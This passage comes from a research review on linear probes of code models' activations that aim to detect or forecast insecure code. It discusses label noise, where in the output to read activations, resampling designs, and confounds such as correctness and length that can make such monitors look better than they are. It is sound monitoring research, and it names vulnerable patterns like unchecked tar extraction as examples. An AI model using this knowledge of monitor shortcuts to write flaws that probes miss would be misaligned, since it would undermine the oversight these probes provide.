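Some of the figures also conflict. In a stricter analysis, Tessa and colleagues count only programs that pass the unit tests and also satisfy CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o. This should give lower rates than the unit tests alone, but the reported rates are higher. For SafeCoder, the rate is 10.2% in the stricter analysis and 3.0% with unit tests alone. They also say that GPT-4o overstates security by only 1.2 to 1.5 times, but that range leaves out SafeCoder, where the factor is about 3.4. The models are also old and weak at programming, so I would not apply the exact ratios to current models. The main finding, that many programs without an alert don't work, doesn't depend on those ratios.

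Labelling each program separately for function and security can change how effective a security method appears. When Peng and colleagues ran CodeLlama 7B on CWEval, 30.8% of its programs worked, and 13.8% both worked and were secure. With SafeCoder's training, these figures fell to 15.4% and 7.4%, so the share of working programs that were insecure barely changed, from 55% to 52%. Earlier evaluations had found SafeCoder's programs much more secure, but they measured security and function on different tasks.

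### What a joint label measures

One remedy is to label a program good only if it works and is secure. This is sensible for ranking coding assistants, but it makes the bad label ambiguous for a probe, because that label covers both working programs with a security flaw and programs that don't work.

Suppose that 40 of 100 programs work and are secure, 20 work and are vulnerable, and 40 are broken. Take a probe that detects perfectly whether a program is broken and knows nothing about security. On the joint label, it must give the 60 bad programs higher scores than the 40 good ones. It ranks the 40 broken programs correctly and ties on the 20 vulnerable ones:

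$$\text{AUC} = \frac{40}{60} \cdot 1 + \frac{20}{60} \cdot 0.5 \approx 0.83.$$

Using the security label alone doesn't solve the problem. The broken programs now count as secure, so the same probe with its sign reversed gets

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{40}{80} \cdot 1 + \frac{40}{80} \cdot 0.5 = 0.75.$$

Only when we compare the 20 vulnerable programs with the 40 secure ones that work does the AUC fall to 0.5, as it should.

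Real data can be even more lopsided. Sternfeld and colleagues trained one set of probes on the joint label, and on their unedited C prompts, about 85 of every 90 CodeLlama failures were programs that didn't work. Yan and Yao used the security label for their safe and vulnerable pairs, and report that too few of the safe programs were correct to compute a reliable direction for correctness. If the vulnerable programs worked more often than the safe ones, a probe trained on these pairs could be detecting correctness instead of security.

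Yan and Yao derived a direction for correctness by generating more programs and pairing safe ones that worked with safe ones that didn't. The cosine similarity between this direction and the safety direction, averaged over all 1,024 attention heads, was between −0.16 and 0.08, depending on the CWE. So the model seems to represent correctness and safety mostly separately, and a joint label would blend them.

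I therefore recommend comparing secure with vulnerable programs only among those that pass the functional test. This filter may remove more of the secure programs and keep the simplest of them, because a security check is extra code that can go wrong. Reporting how many secure and vulnerable programs it removed would show any imbalance. The functional test can also reject good code. In one of Tessa and colleagues' cases, PromSec wrote a working script that created a strong encryption key but didn't define the function the test required. I recommend counting such programs separately, because they aren't evidence that the model wrote insecure code.

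### How wrong labels change the AUC

Even among working programs, some labels will be wrong. Let $a$ be the share of programs marked vulnerable that are really secure, and $b$ the share marked secure that are really vulnerable. Let $A$ be the probe's true AUC. To find the AUC the researcher observes, draw one program from each group. If both labels are right, the probe ranks the pair correctly with probability $A$. If exactly one label is wrong, the two programs are really of the same kind, so the ranking is a coin toss. If both are wrong, the ranking agrees with the labels with probability $1-A$. Together,

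$$A_{\text{obs}} = (1-a)(1-b)A + \big[a(1-b) + b(1-a)\big]\tfrac{1}{2} + ab(1-A),$$

which simplifies to

$$A_{\text{obs}} - 0.5 = (1-a-b)(A-0.5).$$

With a true AUC of 0.80, $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, the observed AUC is $0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.71$, so random label errors make a good probe look mediocre. If 40% of both flagged and unflagged programs are vulnerable, then $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, the factor $1-a-b$ is zero, and even a perfect probe has an observed AUC of 0.5. Labels from an analyser whose flags are barely better than chance, as in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, would produce nearly the same result.

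We can also use the formula to estimate the true AUC from the observed one, but only as precisely as we know $a$ and $b$. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 programs from each group and finds 10 wrong labels among those marked vulnerable and 5 among those marked secure. An observed AUC of 0.71 would then correspond to a true AUC between about 0.75 and 0.87, and uncertainty in the 0.71 itself would widen that range.

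All of this assumes that the labelling errors are independent of the probe's score. Secure programs wrongly marked vulnerable must have the same distribution of scores as other secure programs, and vulnerable programs wrongly marked secure must have the same distribution as other vulnerable ones. The assumption fails if the labelling tool and the probe respond to the same feature of the code. Suppose a model judge labels programs secure if they contain a function named `safe_extract` and vulnerable otherwise, but half the programs in each group are actually vulnerable. A probe that detects the name will get an observed AUC of 1 instead of the 0.5 that the formula predicts, although it can't tell secure from vulnerable code. Testing the probe on new programs won't reveal this if the same judge labels them.

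CodeQL labels carry a similar risk, since a probe may learn to recognise code that triggers the rule. One safeguard is to rename functions and variables and delete comments before running the labelling tool, but compute the activations from the original text. The label then can't depend on the original names. This doesn't help with rules based on operations, such as a search for `startswith`, so a second labelling method that works differently is still necessary.

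### A labelling procedure

1. Fix the language version, state who controls the input and list the attacks that count. Run the functional test on every program and set aside those that fail, with their number.
2. Label the working programs with two methods that fail for different reasons. A security test and CodeQL are a good pair because one runs the program and the other reads it. Two analysers with similar rules are not. Where no test exists, a judge from another model family can take its place, with names and comments removed.
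3. Draw a random sample for human review from every combination of the two labels, including those where the methods agree. The reviewers should not know the labels or the probe's scores.
4. Use the reviewed sample to estimate $a$ and $b$, weighting each combination by its size.
5. Report the disagreements, and give the probe's AUC under each method's labels as well as on the programs where both agree.

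For example, suppose that 1,000 programs work and the security test finds 200 of them vulnerable. CodeQL flags 60 of these 200 and 40 of the other 800, so the two methods disagree on 180 programs. The researcher has 30 programs reviewed from each of the four combinations, 120 in total. Of the 30 that neither method flagged, one turns out to be vulnerable, and so do 15 of the 30 that only CodeQL flagged. The share of wrong labels among the programs that passed the security test is then

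$$b = \frac{760 \cdot \frac{1}{30} + 40 \cdot \frac{15}{30}}{800} \approx 0.06.$$

Without the weighting, the estimate would be 16 out of 60, or 27%, because the sample contains a far larger share of disputed programs than the full set does.

The disputed programs should stay in the dataset. A probe will often do better on the 820 programs where the methods agree, partly because their labels are more accurate and their flaws may be more obvious. If the AUC is 0.85 on those programs and 0.70 on all 1,000 using the security test's labels, the results should include both numbers, along with the reviewers' findings on the 180 disputed programs.

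## Choosing when to read the activations

After labeling the programs, the researcher must choose which activations to give the probe. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct computes 32 residual-stream vectors for each token, so a 300-token program has 9,600. The choice of token is especially important because a high AUC at the end of the prompt supports a different claim from an equally high AUC at the end of the program.

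### Four reading points in the tar function

Suppose the model answers an ordinary request with the unchecked tar function. A probe could read its activations at four places.

| Reading point | In the tar function | Claim it can test | What else could raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | Last token of the request | Forecast, for the prompt as a whole | Topic or difficulty of the task |
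| Before the flaw | Any token up to `tar.` | Forecast, for a single run | Code already on the page |
| Flawed tokens | `extractall(folder)` | Own-output | Wording of the call |
| End of the program | Marker that closes the answer | Own-output, for finished code | Length, libraries, anything else in the program |

The end of the prompt is the cleanest place to test whether activations predict vulnerable code before the model writes it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which probes a model just before it answers a question, points out that the vector there can draw on the whole prompt but not on any generated text. Later vectors mix what the model could work out beforehand with what it has already written.

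Once the model has started writing code but hasn't yet reached the flaw, two runs of the same prompt can have different activations, so a probe can try to predict whether a particular run will be vulnerable. But the code written so far differs too, and a human reader who saw `for member in tar.getmembers():` would also expect a check to follow. A probe at this point therefore has to beat a classifier that sees only the code so far.

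The model computes the activation vector at a flawed token after the software has sampled that token, so the vector can't have affected the choice, which depended on the vector one token earlier. Vectors at flawed tokens are therefore suitable for testing whether the model represents that the code it has written is vulnerable, but not whether it predicts a flaw before writing it.

Finding the tokens that make code vulnerable takes some care. After `tar.extractall(folder`, the model can still avoid the flaw by adding `, filter="data")`, so the flaw is complete only at the closing bracket. A missing check has no tokens of its own, so the best substitute is the operation that the check should have protected. Wendlinger and colleagues note that many flaws are easier to locate, such as a call to C's `gets`, which can't limit how much it reads, instead of `fgets`.

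Marking flaws by hand is slow. *SPLASH* (2026) tests an automatic method on 4,091 insecure programs written by language models, in which a static analyser and a failed security test identified the same vulnerable statement. The method, run with a separate 32-billion-parameter model, ranked that statement first in 58% of the programs and among the top three in 85%. A random order would put it first in 9%. The method is useful for suggesting candidates, but accepting its top suggestion unchecked would mark the wrong statement in about four programs out of ten.

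At the end of the program, the model has all of its code in context. Both programs in a pair also usually end with the same marker, which removes one easy way to tell them apart. But a signal that appears only at the end comes too late to have affected the code.

### What the last token of an edited prompt predicts

Sternfeld and colleagues ran the most detailed test of the forecast claim so far. They used three open-weight code models (CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B) on CWEval tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. On the original prompts, the share of programs that both worked and were secure ranged from 10% (CodeLlama in C) to 56% (Qwen3-Coder in Python).

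Of the 18 random edits at each token, six changed one character, six changed three, and six replaced the whole token with a similar one. The models wrote one program per edited prompt at temperature 0. The edits did more harm than good, especially around the middle of the prompt. The one-character "otherwiseV" edit that removed the tar check changed the 26th of the prompt's 102 tokens, in a sentence about what the function should return. DeepSeek-Coder's new program tested whether the archive and the folder existed, but no longer checked where the files would be written.

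Sternfeld and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the vector at the last prompt token, whether the program would both work and be secure. They trained one probe for each combination of model, language and weakness with enough changed outcomes, using 80% of the edited prompts for training and the other 20% for testing. The mean AUC was about 0.70 for each model.

The AUC varied considerably by type of flaw. Sternfeld and colleagues sorted the types into two families. In input-handling flaws, outside text reaches a sensitive operation, and the usual repair adds a check or conversion before that operation. In what they call secure-defaults flaws, the repair is a safer setting, such as a stronger algorithm or a longer key. The table also includes the AUC of a second set of probes, which predicted only whether the program would work.

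| Family | Type of flaw | AUC, works and is secure | AUC, works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling | Resource exhaustion | 0.857 | – |
| | Command injection | 0.830 | 0.713 |
| | SQL injection | 0.780 | 0.758 |
| | Forged request (API address) | 0.763 | 0.721 |
| | Path traversal (tar) | 0.749 | – |
| | Forged request (subdomain) | 0.741 | 0.718 |
| | Input validation | 0.710 | 0.723 |
| | Injection through `eval` | 0.706 | 0.672 |
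| | XPath injection | 0.640 | 0.665 |
| Unsafe defaults | Weak encryption (AES) | 0.761 | 0.759 |
| | File permissions | 0.728 | 0.695 |
| | Predictable salt | 0.698 | 0.710 |
| | Temporary files | 0.690 | 0.632 |
| | Weak keys (RSA) | 0.684 | 0.679 |
| | Predictable starting value | 0.673 | 0.654 |
| | Slow regular expressions | 0.658 | 0.663 |
| | Signature checks | 0.588 | – |
| | Weak keys (DSA) | 0.584 | 0.611 |

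On the joint target, the input-handling types average 0.753 and the unsafe defaults 0.674. A rank test on the 18 values gave p = 0.009.

### Are structural choices made early?

Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects when the model makes each decision. A path check changes the function's structure, so the model has to decide on it before writing, and the decision shows in the last prompt vector. The choice between a weak and a strong hash changes one word in an otherwise identical call, so the model can make it on reaching that word. The two exceptions fit this account, since repairing the AES task takes several lines, while repairing the XPath task only alters a query string.

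The results for predicting only whether a program works make this reading less convincing. In those results, the input-handling types have an average AUC of 0.731, against 0.675 for unsafe defaults (p = 0.031), so the gap exists even when the probe isn't predicting security. These results cover four input-handling types that aren't in the table and leave out two that are. For the 15 types with both values in the table, the AUCs for the joint label and for whether the program works differ by only 0.03 on average. Since the joint label also counts broken programs as failures, many of these probes may mainly be predicting whether the code will run.

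The p-value also warrants caution. Sternfeld and colleagues introduce the families by describing where the high and low AUCs cluster, so they may have tested the pattern on the same data that suggested it. They did the sorting by hand and say that someone should verify it independently.

Each probe is trained and tested on edits of a single task's prompt, so the AUC of 0.749 on the tar task doesn't show whether the same probe would work on a new task. About 14 of the 18 edits at any token are in the training set, so the probe could also learn that damage to a certain word tends to remove the check. This shortcut wouldn't work everywhere, because at most positions only a few of the 18 edits changed the outcome. A classifier given only the position and content of each edit would show how well the shortcut alone predicts the outcome.

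It is also unclear what it means for the model to choose the hash "late" at temperature 0. Apart from rounding effects, the prompt determines the whole program, including the choice of hash, so random sampling can't explain the lower AUC. The model may compute the choice only when it reaches the call, using vectors from many earlier tokens, in which case a probe on one vector would miss it.

A prompt-end probe that works across many tasks can score much higher. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used such a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt at a programming problem would pass its tests. The probe's AUC was 0.881 on 444 problems. A baseline that used only prompt length reached 0.657, and removing the linear effect of length from the activations lowered the probe's AUC to 0.842.

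But these problems range from easy to hard, so a probe could do well just by recognising the hard ones. Di Cicco doesn't compare the probe with a baseline that uses the benchmark's difficulty ratings. Sternfeld and colleagues' probes can't use differences between tasks, so the two AUCs don't show that correctness is easier to forecast than security. A security probe trained across tasks could take a similar shortcut by learning that unpacking archives is risky and sorting lists is not.

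### A ceiling under random sampling

A probe that reads activations at the end of the prompt must give the same score to every program randomly sampled from that prompt, so it can at best predict the fraction of those programs that are vulnerable. Even a probe that predicts this fraction perfectly may therefore have a modest AUC.

Suppose two equally common prompts produce vulnerable programs at rates of 20% and 60%, and we sample 100 programs from each. This gives 20 + 60 = 80 vulnerable programs and 80 + 40 = 120 secure ones, which form 9,600 pairs of one vulnerable and one secure program. A perfect probe gives the 60% prompt the higher score.

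| Vulnerable program from | Secure program from | Pairs | Probe's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% prompt | 20% prompt | 60 × 80 = 4,800 | Correct |
| 20% prompt | 20% prompt | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | Tie |
| 60% prompt | 60% prompt | 60 × 40 = 2,400 | Tie |
| 20% prompt | 60% prompt | 20 × 40 = 800 | Wrong |

Ties count as half, so

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{4800 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1600 + 2400)}{9600} \approx 0.71.$$

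For any number of prompts, let $q_i$ be the share of programs that come from prompt $i$, $p_i$ its vulnerability rate, and $\bar{p}$ the overall rate. For two prompts with $p_i > p_j$, a perfect probe gains $\tfrac{1}{2}(p_i - p_j)$ over guessing, and adding this up over all pairs of prompts gives

$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sum_{i<j} q_i q_j\,|p_i - p_j|}{2\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}.$$

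If all prompts have the same rate, the AUC ceiling is 0.5. At temperature 0, every rate is 0 or 1, so the ceiling is 1 as long as both outcomes occur. The ceiling therefore doesn't explain why Sternfeld and colleagues' probes reached only about 0.70. An AUC of 0.70 would be close to the ceiling for programs sampled from our two prompts.

A prompt-end probe gives the same score to both programs in a within-prompt pair, so its AUC on these pairs is exactly 0.5. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes the equivalent limit for a probe that predicts answer length. At the end of the prompt, that probe can estimate a typical length for the prompt but not the length of a particular sample.

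Anyone who reports a prompt-end AUC on sampled programs should also report its ceiling. Estimating the ceiling from a few samples gives too high a value, because chance spreads the observed rates apart. If every prompt had a true rate of 30%, the estimate from ten samples per prompt would be about 0.69, while the true ceiling would be 0.5. Another way to estimate it is to rank the prompts by their rates in half of the samples and calculate the AUC of that ranking on the other half. With few samples this estimate is somewhat low, so the ceiling lies between the two estimates.

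Training the probe to predict each prompt's rate of vulnerable programs may be better than training it on single labels. *SecureForge* (2026) estimates such rates from repeated samples and reports 95% credible intervals, which are wide when there are few samples. With a uniform prior, for example, 3 vulnerable programs out of 10 give an interval from 11% to 61%.

### Averaging over a whole program

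Yan and Yao trained their probes on within-prompt pairs, where the end of the prompt is useless, and averaged the residual stream over all $T$ tokens of the response instead:

$$\bar{h}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^{(\ell)}.$$

They fitted a separate linear probe for each CWE and layer. At the best layer, the probes classified 71% to 87% of the validation programs correctly, depending on the CWE. Unlike the SVEN and PatchEval results, these come from code that the probed model wrote itself, under prompts that didn't mention security, so they are the most relevant probing results so far on whether a model represents vulnerabilities in its own code.

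These accuracies are probably somewhat too high. Yan and Yao used the validation programs to pick the best of 200 training rounds for each probe, then reported the best layer on the same programs. The smaller CWEs have about 80 validation pairs, or 160 programs. If 32 probes guessed independently on 160 programs, the best would score about 58%, so choosing the layer can't explain an accuracy of 71% by itself. Programs that appear in both training and validation pairs could also inflate the accuracies.

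The larger problem for the forecast claim is that an average can't show when the signal appeared. Suppose the flaw begins after $k$ tokens. Then

$$\bar{h} = \frac{k}{T}\,\bar{h}_{\text{before}} + \frac{T-k}{T}\,\bar{h}_{\text{after}}.$$

Suppose a 300-token program has a flaw that begins after token 200. If the model registers the flaw only by reading what it has written, the last 100 activation vectors might shift by 3 units along some direction and the first 200 not at all, which moves the average by 1 unit. If the model anticipates the flaw but stops representing it once the code is there, the first 200 vectors might shift by 1.5 units and the last 100 not at all, which also moves the average by 1 unit. A probe that receives only the average can't distinguish these cases from each other, or from a difference in libraries or length that affects the whole program.

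*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports a vulnerability study that replays up to 256 tokens of a reasoning model's output and averages the activations. It limits its claim to information present while the model reads that text. Recording the activations during generation wouldn't show whether the model represented the flaw while writing it, because the average would still include tokens from after the flaw.

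Averaging activations only up to just before the flaw removes the most obvious leak, but the probe can still use the code already written. The average also mixes early and late stages of the program. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), which probes when a reasoning model settles on an answer, therefore uses only a short window of the most recent earlier sentences. For code, a window of a few statements would serve the same purpose. Han and colleagues' SecReason already checks each statement as the model completes it, though it uses security rules instead of activations.

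Averaging may also hide a brief signal. If three tokens out of 300 shift by 3 units, the average moves by only 0.03. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) compared averaging with a learned pooling method that can weight some tokens more than others. Their probes read finished C and C++ functions from PrimeVul and classified about 60% of the test set correctly. Replacing the learned pooling with a plain average lowered validation accuracy by 4.2 points, which suggests that the evidence of a flaw is concentrated in a few tokens. Their probes also received background on the surrounding project, and the model wrote none of the functions, so the result bears only on the recognition claim.

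The simplest way to test whether a model represents that its own code is vulnerable is to read one vector at the end of the flawed statement, without pooling, and compare it with the vector at the end of the corresponding statement in the secure program. If the flawed statement has no counterpart, learned pooling is a reasonable second choice, provided that someone checks which tokens it weights most heavily.

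### Choosing the layer

The layer seems to matter less than the token. In Sternfeld and colleagues' study, the AUC rose slightly over the first third of the network and then levelled off. They selected layer 48 of 80 for CodeLlama, 25 of 62 for DeepSeek-Coder and 34 of 48 for Qwen3-Coder, but the neighbouring options were nearly as good. Lbath and Amini combined four layers spread between 38% and 85% of the model's depth, and using a single layer instead made no significant difference.

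Yan and Yao's best layers were 9 to 11 out of 32 for four of their CWEs, but the last layer for missing certificate checks. Results at the last layer need extra care because a linear step turns that layer's vector into the scores for the next token. A probe there may only detect that the model is about to write `verify=False`, which would be a correct prediction one token ahead but wouldn't require any representation of security.

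The layer should be chosen without using the test programs. Di Cicco did this with nested cross-validation. He divided the problems into training and test sets 50 times, and each time chose the layer using only the training set. He chose each of the eight layers he tried at least once, and layer 30 of 36 most often. With sampled programs, the splits used to choose the layer should also keep all programs from the same prompt together.

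### Stopping a program and sampling what comes next

None of these studies shows when a flaw becomes likely as the model writes a program. A direct way to find out is to stop the model partway, let it finish the program many times, and count how often the flaw appears. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced this kind of resampling to find tokens at which a text could turn towards a different outcome. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) similarly describes vulnerabilities as wrong turns at particular points in a tree of possible programs, but adds that real flaws seldom depend on a single token.

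The quantity of interest is the chance of a flaw given the prompt and the first $t$ tokens:

$$\pi_t = P(\text{flaw} \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_t).$$

At $t = 0$ this is the prompt's vulnerability rate, and at the end of the program it is 0 or 1. At each step, the current value equals the average of the possible next values, weighted by the probability of each token:

$$\pi_t = \sum_v P(v \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_t)\;\pi_{t+1}(v).$$

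In the tar task, the counts might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Text so far | Vulnerable continuations out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 40 |
| `with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:` | 45 |
| …followed by `for member in tar.getmembers():` | 8 |
| …or followed by `tar.extractall(folder` | 85 |
| …and then `)` | 100 |

The researcher then fits a probe that predicts these estimates from the activations at the same tokens and tests it on held-out prompts. If the probe's score rises and falls with $\pi_t$ before the flaw is complete, that supports the forecast claim for single runs. If the score stays flat until the closing bracket and then jumps, the model represents the flaw, if at all, only after writing it. That would count against the forecast claim but be compatible with the own-output claim.

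No probe can do better than $\pi_t$ on average, because activations depend only on the text so far and what comes next is sampled at random. Setting $t = 0$ gives the limit for probes that read activations at the end of the prompt. This limit rises towards 1 at later points.

Interpreting a probe's success requires two comparisons, one with a classifier that predicts the same estimates from the code so far alone, and one with a predictor that uses the model's next-token probabilities. Just before the model writes `safe_load` or `load`, those probabilities nearly determine the outcome, and the last layer must contain them, so a probe will do well there even if the model represents nothing about security. A forecast is more informative when it comes many tokens ahead, or when the probe was trained on other types of flaw.

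Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how many continuations such a test needs. They resampled answers to multiple-choice questions from two models of 8 billion parameters, using nearly two billion tokens in total. With few samples, the curves were jagged. With hundreds, they became smooth except for sudden changes at a few tokens, and the error shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$ for $S$ samples. For a flaw with a 30% chance, 100 continuations give a standard error of

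$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.046,$$

and 25 continuations give twice that.

Stopping less often saves money but can miss the turning points. With 30 samples per point, Bigelow and colleagues found an average error near sudden changes of 0.07 when they stopped at every fourth token and 0.16 at every sixteenth, where they effectively missed the change. Their method for smoothing the curves works well where the curves change little, but does slightly worse than the raw counts at the largest jumps. Since an unsafe default might depend on a single token, it would be better to stop at every token near the critical call and use the raw counts there, with widely spaced stops elsewhere.

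Sampling takes a moderate amount of compute for a small model. Generating 100 continuations, averaging 150 tokens, from each of 30 stopping points in a 300-token program takes 450,000 tokens. Two hundred programs would take 90 million, about a twentieth of what Bigelow and colleagues used. Labelling is harder because each of the resulting 600,000 continuations needs a functional test and a security test, so only tasks with automatic tests are practical.

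As of late 2026, no published study seems to have applied this design to vulnerable code. The closest parallel is *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which used activations to predict, at each token of a model's reasoning, how uncertain its final answer was. Sternfeld and colleagues propose a simpler experiment that uses probes during generation, which should detect the unsafe defaults that probes at the end of the prompt miss. Without resampling, though, a probe applied at the token `md5` would appear to confirm their prediction just by detecting that word.

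### What the two families of flaw should look like

If Sternfeld and colleagues are right about timing, repeated continuations should produce different curves for the two families.

| Stage | Missing path check | Weak hash |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | Chance of a flaw already close to 0 or 1, and the probe follows it | Chance often in between, with little for the probe to follow |
| Code before the critical call | Little change | Little change |
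| Critical call | Little change | Jump at the token that names the algorithm |

There is some evidence against the strict version for input handling. Yan and Yao found well over a thousand pairs each for path traversal and cross-site scripting in which the same prompt led to both a secure and a vulnerable program. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the same activations at the end of the prompt in both cases, so for these prompts the outcome wasn't yet determined at that point. A weaker version could still be true, in which the outcome is determined within the first few lines of code, for instance when the model opens a loop over the archive's members.

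For unsafe defaults, a jump at one token would occur only if the model were undecided when it reached that token. SPLASH gives some reason to doubt that this is typical. When it ranked statements by the model's uncertainty, the vulnerable one came first in only 5% of programs, less often than in a random order. SPLASH doesn't report this separately for the two families, but if the models write most weak hashes with little uncertainty, the chance of a flaw would be close to 1 well before the call. A late decision then wouldn't explain the prompt-end probe's low AUC on these flaws.

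## Ruling out other explanations for a successful probe

Suppose a probe reads one vector at the end of the critical statement and scores the vulnerable program above the secure one in 65% of within-prompt pairs. The model may represent that the code is insecure, but the two programs also differ in other ways, and a probe trained on security labels will use any difference that predicts those labels.

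### Five things the probe might detect instead

Task difficulty, already a concern with Di Cicco's probe, can explain a good score only when the test compares programs from different prompts. When both programs come from the same prompt, the task is equally difficult for both, so a probe that responds only to difficulty will have a win-rate of about 50%.

General correctness, by contrast, can differ between two answers to one prompt. Suppose 80% of the vulnerable programs work but only 50% of the secure ones do. A probe that ignores security and gives working programs higher scores will score the vulnerable program higher when only that program works, which happens in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of pairs. It will tie in the 50% of pairs where both programs work or neither does. Counting ties as half, its win-rate is 65%, the same as in the example above.

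A third possible explanation is that the probe detects the model's uncertainty. If next-token entropy is usually higher when the model writes a check, a probe can use that difference. To control for this, researchers can compute the average entropy over each program and over its critical statement, then keep only pairs in which the two programs have nearly equal values on both measures. A probe that relies on uncertainty will fall to about 50% accuracy on those pairs.

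Program length is easy to measure, and Di Cicco shows one way to remove it. For each activation $h_j$, he fitted a straight line to the training data that predicts $h_j$ from the length $L$, then subtracted the prediction:

$$h_j' = h_j - (a_j + b_j L).$$

His probe read the end of the prompt, so $L$ was the length of the prompt. For finished programs, $L$ would be the length of the program. A path check makes a program longer, so subtracting everything related to length may also remove part of a real security signal. A simpler test keeps only the pairs in which the vulnerable program is longer. A probe that classifies short programs as vulnerable will get nearly all of these pairs wrong.

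The last alternative explanation is that the probe detects particular functions. Yan and Yao had GPT-4.1 classify how the secure program in each CODESEC-PAIRS pair avoids the flaw. For unsafe deserialization, 71% of the secure programs replace a dangerous function with a safe one, such as `pickle.loads` with `json.loads`. If a detector that looks only for the dangerous functions flagged the vulnerable program in each of those pairs and nothing else, it would correctly classify 71% of vulnerable programs and all secure ones, for an accuracy of about 86%. The probes reached 71–87% across the five CWEs, so such a detector might do as well. It would do worse on path traversal, where only 12% of the secure programs swap a function and GPT-4.1 found no single dominant change in 64%.

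### Why correctness is the leading rival

*Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that a model's activations predict whether its own program works. The study had five open-weight code models write ten programs per task and used tests to decide which were correct. Its method, OPENIA, trains a small neural network to predict the test result from the activation vector at the last token the model generated. On short standalone tasks, with 10% of the tasks kept out of training, it was right for 73–79% of programs, depending on the model.

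A study that probes for insecure code can follow nearly the same procedure as one that probes for correctness: sample ten programs per prompt, label them and fit a probe. Only the label differs. If vulnerability and correctness are related, the vulnerability probe can succeed by detecting correctness.

Some of OPENIA's success may come from detecting task difficulty. Bui and colleagues had the models rate each task's difficulty, and OPENIA did clearly better on easy and hard tasks than on medium ones. A probe that responded only to difficulty would produce the same pattern, because most answers to easy tasks pass and most answers to hard ones fail, while medium tasks have many of both. Bui and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the activations reflect the model's confidence.

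Another OPENIA experiment compared answers to the same task. The model wrote several candidates, and OPENIA picked the one it scored highest. This raised the share of tasks solved by one to six percentage points, for example from 51% to 57% for CodeLlama 7B. A probe that detected only task difficulty would have scored all candidates for a task about equally, so picking the highest would not have helped. OPENIA therefore does seem to detect something about individual programs, and this signal could inflate a win-rate on within-prompt pairs.

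OPENIA's results are weaker on tasks set inside existing software projects. It was right for 75–86% of programs, but 75–88% of those programs failed their tests, so always predicting failure would have done about as well. Its accuracy fell to 56–69% when it was trained on one benchmark and tested on another. In that setting, always predicting success would have been more accurate for two of the five models. A security probe could plausibly use correctness as a shortcut, but these results don't show that the shortcut would work well on unfamiliar tasks.

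### Comparing only programs that work

Comparing working programs only with each other, as recommended earlier for the labels, is also the most direct way to control for correctness. For a probe, this takes three steps.

1. Run the functional test on both programs in each pair, and keep the pair only if both pass.
2. Fit the probe again on these pairs. A probe fitted on all pairs may give weight to correctness, which would only add noise here.
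3. Measure the win-rate on working pairs from tasks that were absent from training.

If the probe was detecting correctness, its win-rate will fall to about 50%. If the win-rate stays near 65%, correctness in this narrow sense isn't the explanation.

A researcher can also test each probe on the other's task. A correctness probe is trained on secure programs, some working and some broken. It should not be able to distinguish the secure program from the vulnerable one in the working pairs, since both work. The security probe should also be unable to distinguish working from broken programs when both are secure. If it can, it is detecting more than insecurity.

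Yan and Yao have data for the second test, with roughly 400 pairs per CWE in which both programs are secure and only one works. They compared the average directions for safety and correctness but did not try the safety probes on the correctness pairs or the correctness probes on the safety pairs. To collect enough programs, they steered the model toward secure code, so the programs aren't entirely ordinary output.

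Sternfeld and colleagues could also run a test on working programs, because they separately count the prompt edits that changed a program's security but not whether it worked. Training the probe only on edited prompts that led to working programs would isolate security, though some tasks would have too few examples left.

Two working programs may still differ in quality, since functional tests mostly use ordinary input. A security flaw is a failure on unusual input, so a tar function that doesn't check for hostile file names may come from a run in which the model was generally careless about special cases. To check this, the researcher can collect working programs that fail on rare but harmless input, such as an empty archive, and pair them with programs that handle it. A probe for insecurity should score both programs in a pair about equally, while a probe for carelessness will score the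 failing program higher.

### A classifier that sees only the text

To test whether token counts alone would do as well as the probe, the researcher can count how often each token and each pair of neighbouring tokens appears in each program, then fit a logistic regression to these counts. The regression should use the same training programs, labels and test pairs as the probe. The counts should also cover the prompt, since the model's activations depend on it too.

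*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that ten simple features of a model's visible answers predicted correctness on new data at least as well as probes on its activations did. The answers were not code, but the result is a warning against reporting only a probe's score.

If word counts predict vulnerability as well as the probe does, crude cues are enough to explain the probe's score. The model may still represent insecurity, but the experiment provides no evidence that it does.

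Carefully chosen tasks can give a clearer answer. `pickle.loads` is dangerous when a stranger supplies the data and mostly harmless when the program reads back a file that it wrote itself and that nobody else can change. The researcher can write prompts for both situations and sample programs that use either `pickle.loads` or `json.loads`. Let $s$ be the probe's average score before the logistic function, and compare how much `pickle` raises it in each situation:

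$$I = \big(s_{\text{pickle, upload}} - s_{\text{json, upload}}\big) - \big(s_{\text{pickle, own file}} - s_{\text{json, own file}}\big).$$

A linear classifier on single-word counts adds a fixed amount for each word, so `pickle` raises the score by the same amount in both situations and $I = 0$, provided the rest of the code is similar. A signal of insecurity should make $I$ positive, because the choice of function affects security only for the upload. The other words will also vary between real programs, so the comparison needs many programs in each of the four groups.

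### A second model that reads the same code

A probe on the writer's activations might detect something only the writer has, such as an early plan to leave out the check, or it might detect what any competent model computes when it reads the program. To distinguish these, the researcher gives the same prompts and programs to a second model by teacher forcing, records its activations at the same places in the text, and fits a new probe with the same procedure.

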